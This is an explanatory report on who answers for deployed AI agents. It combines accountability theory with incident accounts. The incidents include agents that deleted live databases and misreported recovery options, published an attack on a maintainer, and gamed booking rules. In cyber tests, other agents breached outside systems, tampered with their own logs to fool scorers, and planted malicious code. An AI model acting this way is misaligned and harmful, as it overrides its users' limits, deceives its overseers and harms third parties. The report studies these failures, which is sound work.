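# Accountability for Deployed AI Agents: Ownership, Oversight Across Teams and Audit Readiness

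## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI agent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools to reach a goal, with limited human direction. Organisations use agents to answer customers, change databases, write code and make payments, often with nobody approving each step. When an agent does something it should not have done, somebody has to explain it, put it right and pay for any damage. Political theorists, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have all written about who that should be. They all use the terms accountability, responsibility, liability and ownership, but do not always mean the same things by them.

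### From text to action

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) admits in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents. Agents typically do some independent planning and some decision-making, and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. They are usually built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot move money or delete a file by itself, so developers connect it to tools such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment service. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four regulators, uses this loop to distinguish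 agents from other programs in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), so looking things up does not by itself make a program an agent.

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm mostly when a reader believes it, and that reader has a chance to notice the mistake. An agent's action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, takes effect without a reader in between. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures are now problems of the whole system and not only of content. Better model training can make them rarer, but it provides no way to find out afterwards what happened.

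How serious an agent's mistake is depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings and can reschedule them with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also distinguishes erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment for the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, which exceed the agent's permitted scope, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires.

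Two scales, which IMDA calls autonomy and action-space, describe how far a particular agent can go. Autonomy is how much the agent may decide for itself. It depends partly on the instructions, since a detailed procedure leaves the agent less to decide than "use your judgement" does, and partly on how closely people are involved. At the tightest setting, a person approves every action. Looser settings require approval only at significant steps, or only at critical ones such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the loosest, the agent needs no approval, though somebody may audit its work later.

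Action-space is the range of things the agent can do. It depends on the agent's tools and their permissions, which determine whether it works in a sealed test environment, inside the company's own systems or on outside services, and whether it can only read data or also change it.

An agent can be high on one scale and low on the other. In IMDA's illustration, one software-engineering agent can search and read any file without asking, but cannot change files or access external systems. Another can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step. A third browses, writes code, tests it and deploys it on its own. In every case, people decided where the agent sits on the scales by granting its permissions, writing its instructions and choosing the point at which a person must approve. They may or may not be able to explain and defend those decisions later.

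### A refund of £180

In this invented example, a British retailer uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads the customer's message, checks the order and pays a refund if the retailer's policy allows one. It can pay up to £100 on its own, but a member of the customer service staff must approve any larger payment first. One day the agent pays £180 to a customer whose return period had ended and whose goods were not faulty. The retailer should have refused the refund.

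Nobody yet knows how the payment got past the £100 limit. An employee may have approved it after glancing at the agent's summary, in which case the agent proposed a wrong payment and the human check did not catch it. Or the agent may have paid without asking because someone had set the limit up badly, which would make the payment unauthorised as well as wrong.

Such an agent is ordinary. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses refund requests as a worked example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), and the DRCF describes a hypothetical large retailer whose assistant starts refunds within preset spending limits. On IMDA's scales, the agent has a fairly narrow action-space, though it can pay out money, and people approve only the critical steps.

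### Accountability, and the words around it

Much of the writing on accountability for AI starts from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which he asked whether European Union officials and agencies were accountable to anyone. He found the word too vague to answer the question, so he narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

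In the retailer's case, the head of customer service might be the actor and the finance director the forum. The head of customer service reports what happened to the £180. The finance director asks why the return date did not stop the payment, decides whether the answer is good enough, and can order changes or discipline someone if it is not.

Scholars have disagreed about whether that last power belongs in the definition, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks it does, because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes one, separates being held to account from merely passing on information. He prefers the milder word "consequences", partly because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish and still get people redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same condition to AI and adds that punishment is only a means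 to better conduct in future, so Kun's model of the process ends with changes to the AI system.

This narrow definition excludes some things often called accountability. If the retailer published all its agent's records on a website, that would be transparency. It would become accountability only once a forum questioned the retailer about the records. The £100 rule is a form of control because it directs conduct in advance, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, although somebody may well have to account for how the rule worked.

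In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished accountability as a mechanism, the relation just described, from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation. Official statements on AI lean towards the virtue. Under the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, organisations are expected to make sure their AI systems function properly and to demonstrate this, for example through documentation. The principle specifies no forum or consequences, so a company could satisfy much of it without ever having to answer difficult questions.

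Responsibility is the loosest of the four words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that it can look backward, to who was at fault, or forward, to who has a duty to do what. An earlier version of the same entry lists four senses distinguished by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and in the refund case each can apply to a different party. The agent is causally responsible because its action moved the money. The head of customer service has role-responsibility because the job includes making sure that refunds follow policy. An employee who approved the payment had capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand the payment and refuse it. Whoever must pay or take the punishment has liability-responsibility.

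Liability, more narrowly, is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It can exist without any explanation, as when a company settles a claim and says nothing.

The accountable owner of an AI agent is the named person inside the organisation who answers for its purpose, limits and outcomes. Ownership in this sense has little to do with property, though the property sense also appears in the literature. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses "ownership without liability" to describe software companies that own a product and disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

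A person can also be accountable without being at fault. Cooper and colleagues read Bovens as leaving four questions open: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. People who did nothing wrong may be accountable because they hold a senior position, can give the best explanation or have the money to pay. For Cooper and colleagues, blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone accountable, but it is not required. For example, an owner who joined the retailer last week may have to answer for a limit that a predecessor set.

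Who is owed an explanation depends on the kind of mistake. An undeserved refund costs the retailer money, so the forum is likely to be internal, such as a finance director or an auditor. If the agent had refused a refund that the law required, the explanation would have been owed to the customer, the CMA and perhaps a court.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that the agent itself cannot be the actor, because nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. An agent will produce an explanation if asked, which at least imitates the reporting and the questioning, but it cannot bear the consequences. The retailer can switch the agent off or rewrite its instructions, but these are repairs, and a person decides on them. Some legal scholars have proposed making AI systems directly liable. Nguyen and colleagues reply that better engineering or regulation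 could not supply the missing capacities.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

None of this is much use if the finance director cannot find out what happened. Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when an auditor can tell whether the agent followed the rules and, if it didn't, who was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. They break auditability down into five conditions, ranging from a usable record of each action to protection against tampering. Auditing is the process of reconstructing events from the evidence and reaching a verdict.

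At the retailer, someone audits the refund the next morning by checking the order history and the approval log. Auditability depends on an earlier decision about what the log would contain. If the log has no field for the approver's name, the auditor won't be able to recover it, however diligent they are.

Their definition of accountability requires less than Bovens's. Nobody has to come forward or face consequences, so an auditor's flawless finding about the £180 could satisfy it even if everybody then ignored the finding. The difference affects their central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The claim almost follows logically from their own definition, but it is too strong under Bovens's, because a forum can question a retailer that kept no records and judge it harshly for not keeping them. Without evidence, however, the forum cannot reach a fair judgement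 about particular people.

### The people who could answer

The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent in its own work or offers it to its customers. IMDA's simplified chain runs from model developers, through platform and tool suppliers, to system providers, then the deployer and finally the end users. If the retailer bought its agent ready-made, a system provider assembled the product from a model developer's language model, a platform provider's service for running the agent, and a payment company's tool for sending the money. The end users are the customers who write in and the retailer's own staff, who count because they work with the agent's output.

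One firm can hold several of these roles. A retailer that built its own agent would be both system provider and deployer. A technology company that ran its own model on its own platform to serve its own shoppers would hold nearly all of them. A deployer is still accountable when it buys from others. IMDA holds that deploying organisations, and the people who oversee agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if someone else designed it, though the legal duties of each party are a larger subject.

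The supply chain was in place before the customer complained. The refund also has a delegation chain of its own, which is the sequence of people, agents and tools through which an instruction passed before the action. Here it runs from the customer's message to the agent, perhaps to an employee for approval, and on to the payment tool. Some people belong to only one of the chains, and the manager who chose the £100 limit appears in neither. A finance director who wants someone to answer for the £180 could therefore turn to any of these:

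- the customer, who may have misdescribed the order
- the employee who approves refunds above £100, if the request ever reached one
- the head of customer service, who decides how much time the staff have for each approval
- the agent's accountable owner, if the retailer named one
- the product and engineering staff who connected the agent to the payment system and set up the limit
- the security staff who granted its permissions
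- the executives who allowed an agent to pay refunds and settled on £100
- the system provider, and behind it the payment company, the platform provider and the model developer

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) also asks whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation, but does not resolve the question.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide who should answer when many people were involved. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts and regulators often do, which spares them the work of finding the individual. It can start at the top, so that the chief executive answers to the outside world and then questions the managers below. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, though Bovens thinks this suits only small bodies such as cabinets, since it treats the clerk who processed the figures the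 same as the director who ordered a fraud. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach morally far more adequate than the hierarchical and collective ones. It also requires the most evidence, because the finance director would have to establish who set the limit, who saw the request and what each of them knew at the time.

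## What happened in incidents where responsibility had not been settled?

The £180 refund is a made-up example, but real agents have done worse. Since July 2025, agents have deleted two live databases, publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, taken a stranger off a gym's waiting list and, during safety tests, got into the systems of organisations not involved in them. In most of these cases, people started working out who should be held accountable only after the damage was done.

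### Replit: a freeze without a lock

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from customers' plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, during his 12-day trial of the product. It did so during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Fortune (2025) quoted the agent's message to Lemkin: "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

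Lemkin gave the agent its instructions, while Replit controlled which systems it could access. The freeze evidently was not technically enforced, because the agent could write to the live database while it was still developing the software.

The agent that had deleted the data also wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, could not help because every version was gone. For a while, he had no other information about whether the data still existed. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked, though Fortune describes the recovery as manual.

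Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly two days after Lemkin's posts and called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV reported that he offered a refund and promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without touching the code. Responsibility was easy to assign because Replit supplied both the agent and the database.

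### PocketOS: three companies and one token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept the company's data with the cloud host Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) is Crane's long account of the incident.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane says he is writing on a Saturday, places the deletion "yesterday afternoon" and gives 23 April as the day before it. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) dates his post 25 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also lists the deletion under 24 April.

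According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found that some login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent Railway one request, which deleted the live database in nine seconds. The request also deleted the backups, because Railway stored each volume's backups inside that volume.

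OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage. Crane's own figure was for how long he had waited when he posted, which was more than 30 hours, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were already working again by then, using a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday morning, people had turned up to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

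Crane complains that the protection Cursor advertised consisted of written instructions. Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging live systems. The agent still broke the rules in its instructions, and Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that limits must be enforced through the tokens and by the service that performs the deletion. He overlooks further support for this argument in the wording of one rule. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbade destructive git commands, which alter the recorded history of a project's code. Deleting a volume at a cloud host is not a git command, so an agent could have followed that rule exactly and still wiped the database.

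Against Railway, Crane argues that:

- a single request could delete live data without any confirmation
- "backups" in the same volume as the original protected against very little
- a token made for one small purpose had power over everything
- Railway was nonetheless encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its service

Abdelwahab (2026), writing on Railway's blog, replied that the API had behaved in the way automated scripts rely on, since a program with a valid token requested a deletion and the API carried it out. The post also lists four levels of access, from broad to narrow, which is hard to reconcile with Crane's claim that every token gave full access. But Abdelwahab concedes that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while programs using the API had no such period. Railway's staff knew about this difference. An employee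 explained it in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, after another customer lost a volume on 13 April.

Others put more of the blame on PocketOS, which left a working credential where a coding agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Jacobs stresses both the agent's access to live infrastructure and the missing backup. The Daily WTF criticized the stored token, as did a user in a forum thread opened by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Crane answers that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. This is a fair complaint about Railway's design, but it also means PocketOS had not checked. He quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but objects that it was buried.

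These criticisms are compatible, since Cursor could have blocked the command, Railway could have delayed it, and PocketOS could have kept a copy elsewhere. Any one of these steps would have prevented most of the loss. Crane's post does not mention anyone at PocketOS whose job was to know what the token permitted or where the backups were, though in such a small company that person was probably Crane.

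Railway recovered the data, and its chief executive informed Crane on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Deletions through the API now also take 48 hours to become final, and Railway is reconsidering its token permissions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Matplotlib: an agent with no known operator

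In February 2026 an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, turned it down under a policy that the Casualty Actuarial Society describes as requiring human contributors. Willison (2026) recorded at the time that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent had also searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* (2026), which reported that the agent was still running and that nobody had claimed responsibility for it.

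The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, and Shambaugh published their explanation in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator said they had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They set it up with OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, on an isolated machine with its own accounts. They switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

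The operator therefore controlled every safeguard but used few of them. The agent could publish without review. When it told the operator about a comment on GitHub, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days. A file describing the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared.

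GitHub kept a record of what the agent did on the site, but Shambaugh had no log of the operator's messages or of the agent's other activity, so he could only estimate who was responsible. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. He based this on clues such as an unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity and differences in punctuation between the agent's posts and the operator's. These are guesses by the target of the attack, though he also gives the evidence against the explanation he favours. A complete log could have settled most of the question.

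Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. In Bovens's terms, the operator has explained their conduct but is not accountable, because nobody can impose consequences on a person they cannot identify.

### A place on a gym's waiting list

The gym case is much smaller but the closest to everyday use. On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice about an incident that ABC News had reported the day before. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal.

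ASD (2026) treats this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal by a route its user did not intend. It advises users to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and businesses to find the weaknesses in their software and check who is using it. The notice relies on the news report, names neither the assistant's maker nor the gym, and describes no log of what happened. It also does not identify who owed an explanation to the customer who lost the place. That customer had no dealings with the agent and no way to set limits on it.

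### Agents under test that reached real systems

AI developers test how well their models can break into computers, so that they know which safeguards the models need. They usually turn some safeguards off for these tests to measure what a model can do without them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real outsiders.

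OpenAI's case became public on 16 July, when the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had detected and stopped an AI agent in its systems, reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was.

The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how OpenAI found the source of the breach. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address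 in its own investigation. The two companies identified the source by comparing records. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, and in later updates to its public disclosure (OpenAI, 2026) it promised to notify the owners of other services that the agents had used. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

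OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June an alert led responders to the cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. In early July the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The worst of the intrusion at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

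METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined the events of 7 to 13 July using about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. They had also broken in chiefly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that they were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI has since shut down the internal model most involved, restricted its research systems' access to the internet, extended its monitoring and begun to centralise incident response. It did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

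OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. They did have access, without either company knowing, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests.

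Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach then had noticed nothing, though the earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to get repairs made, but it does not settle which company should have checked the connection beforehand.

The search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic disclosed it in September. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. By then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had installed a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It had also asked outside testers to check each environment's isolation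 before every evaluation. It admitted that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. The evaluation itself had no live monitoring, but AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic through general monitoring on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

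In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reported that a student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, warned the project's maintainer, and that the agent then used a fake account to try to discredit Demir. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users involved and contacted other affected parties. AISI now requires staff to justify any internet access and is introducing live monitoring that can block an action.

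AISI also published the exact instructions it had given the agents. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that OpenAI and Anthropic had not done so. He concluded from AISI's instructions that the agents had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any, a judgement an outsider could not have made from a summary.

### What a confession is worth

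Crane presents the PocketOS agent's explanation as "the agent on the record, in writing". Reporters gave similar attention to the Replit agent, which, according to Tom's Hardware, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted, rated its conduct 95 out of 100 on a catastrophe scale. An agent's confession is weak evidence because it is text that a model produces in reply to a question. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be recovered, which could be checked.

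In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It based this on what the models had written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that account and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. Its researchers had stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Rewording the questions also changed the answers.

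Those experiments show that such an answer can depend on how somebody asks, but they involved only one model in the middle of a cyber test, so they do not prove that the PocketOS confession was false. Railway's own account confirms the main facts, that the agent found a token and used it to request the deletion, so only the explanation of why the agent did so depends on the confession.

### Where the cases agree and differ

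| Case | Missing safeguard, and who controlled it | Who noticed | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separation of development and live data (Replit) | The customer | Replit |
| PocketOS | A block on the command (Cursor), a delay on deletion (Railway), a backup elsewhere (PocketOS) | The founder | Railway to PocketOS, and PocketOS to its customers |
| Matplotlib | Review before publication (the operator) | The person attacked | The operator, anonymously |
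| Gym booking | Approval of changes (the user), enforcement of booking rules (whoever ran the system) | Not reported | Nobody named |
| OpenAI | Effective isolation, and a decision to stop (OpenAI) | The victim, then OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | A check that the tests were offline (Anthropic and Irregular) | Anthropic, up to seven months later | Anthropic |
| AISI | Live monitoring and limits on internet use (AISI) | AISI's security team and an outside student | AISI |

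Published incidents are a selected sample. Lemkin, Crane and Shambaugh wrote publicly about their cases and the press covered them, while the testing cases are known largely because the organisations chose to disclose them. Anthropic's victims might never have found out otherwise. METR has documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour and wants companies to track them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). Nobody can calculate a failure rate from cases that surfaced this way, or tell whether companies with clear ownership have fewer incidents.

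Several of the failed limits were only text that a model had to read and act on, namely Replit's freeze, the rules at PocketOS and Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. OpenAI did have a technical barrier, but its agents got past it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against grouping the three testing cases together, because each involved a different failure of control and needs a different fix. It also notes that none of them happened in ordinary commercial use, unlike the deletions at Replit and PocketOS.

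Martin (2026), in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, concludes from the testing cases that every agent has an owner who is responsible for it. He praises AISI for accepting ownership of the agents even though other organisations had built the models. AISI's ownership was clear from the start, but its agents still misbehaved from 25 to 28 July before anyone there noticed. Clear ownership may well have helped AISI respond quickly, but it did not prevent the incident.

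Responsibility was also unsettled in different ways. With matplotlib, nobody knew who the operator was. At PocketOS, three known companies each controlled part of the protection, and at Anthropic, two organisations misunderstood each other about a connection that neither had checked. OpenAI staff had traced an alert to the evaluation two weeks before the worst of the intrusion and decided to let the evaluation continue, so Martin's claim that nobody was watching in any of the testing cases oversimplifies what happened there.

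## Why is responsibility for an agent's actions hard to assign?

At PocketOS, three companies each controlled a safeguard that could have saved most of the data, so each could blame the other two. Political theorists described this kind of situation decades before anyone deployed an AI agent. Others have since argued that some machines are too unpredictable for anyone to deserve blame for what they do, and that people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine. These explanations can all apply to the same incident, but they rest on different premises, some weaker than others.

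### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson, like Bovens, would judge each person separately rather than blame the person at the top or the whole organisation.

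*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out two tests for assigning responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Many excuses fail these tests. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who chose not to know or negligently failed to find out. Officials who say they had no choice usually had other options but disliked them.

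The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is harder to deal with. We normally say that an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose that an engineer set the retailer's £100 limit wrongly, so the agent never asked for approval, and that the employee who handled approvals accepted every request. If the engineer had set the limit correctly, the employee would still have approved the £180 refund, and if the employee had been careful, the agent would still have paid it without asking. Correcting only one mistake would not have prevented the loss, so under the normal test neither person caused it. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been sufficient. By this test, both people caused the refund.

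A recent attempt to calculate shares of responsibility runs into the same difficulty. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution to a harm as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had that party's decisions been removed)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to this number, but only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap through measures such as standards, monitoring or compensation. In the refund case with two mistakes, the engineer and the employee each have a contribution of zero, so the formula, taken literally, assigns all the responsibility to institutions. Hu and colleagues call the measure a theoretical anchor, which investigators would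 have to estimate from an agent's records.

They also describe a version of the problem of many hands in which an agent combines several add-on skills, each of which a reviewer has found safe, and the combination breaks a regulation. Thompson's tests depend on finding a faulty act by someone, and here there may not be one unless it was someone's job to test the combination.

Even where Thompson's tests do identify people, he admits that the harm an organisation does can be greater than the sum of their faults.

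### Four barriers in computing

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, later updated for machine learning. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people deserve blame for a harm when they caused it through faulty conduct. She expected that, as society came to rely on computers, it would become more common for nobody to step forward and answer for such harms. Her four barriers to accountability are:

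- **Many hands**, which obscure who caused the harm. No single person at a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault.
- **Bugs**, which obscure whether anyone was at fault, because developers present errors as an unavoidable feature of software.
- **The computer as scapegoat**, where people stop looking for a responsible human once they have blamed the machine.
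- **Ownership without liability**, the software companies' disclaimers already mentioned, which let a firm avoid answering even when it is clearly to blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first barrier with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up on accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any one person, because any one failing might not have been fatal without the others.

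Machine learning has made the second barrier harder to remove. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected errors. This is more plausible than the old excuse about bugs, because statistical models do make some mistakes. But better tools can make some of these errors avoidable, and a developer who ignores a new way to catch an error can no longer call it inevitable.

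Nissenbaum's third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. She compares the computer to a bullet, which plays a part in a shooting but cannot be blamed because it has no intentions. People are more tempted to blame an AI agent because it can apologize for its mistakes.

### The responsibility gap

With many hands, there are too many candidates for blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with some machines there are none. His argument has five steps:

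1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who starts it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If it departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
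3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for its actions.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The lift has adjusted its own settings since it was installed, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. The delay is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

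The third step needs adjusting for AI agents. Unlike the lift's program, the language model inside an agent usually stays the same while the agent works. But agents can keep notes that affect what they do later, and some, like the matplotlib agent, can rewrite their own instructions. Even without such changes, nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do with a general goal and a set of tools. So it is reasonable to accept that people often cannot predict an agent's particular actions.

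The fourth step is much weaker, because people can foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular one. Matthias thinks that knowing how often a machine goes wrong would not help, since a statistic is no guarantee against error. Thompson, by contrast, thinks an executive can be responsible without having foreseen which subordinate would neglect which procedure, as long as the executive should have known that such mistakes were probable.

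Thompson's standard seems better for agents. Nobody could have predicted that the PocketOS agent would find that token on that Friday. But anyone who knew that the token could delete the live database, and that a coding agent could read it, could have foreseen that an agent might misuse it. Whether PocketOS was negligent in not knowing this is a familiar kind of question.

What people ought to foresee also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and was surprised by how fast it spread. His surprise may have been a fair excuse then, but few people would accept it now. A company that gives an agent write access to its only copy of a database today has less excuse than Lemkin or Replit had in July 2025.

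Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the decision to supply the lift rather than for what the lift did, and the decision to deploy an agent can be judged in the same way. The remaining responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias suggests, covering cases in which people took reasonable care in building, setting up and supervising an agent and it still did harm.

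### The moral crumple zone

People may still blame someone when there is no fair candidate. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame often falls on a human operator who had only limited control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human.

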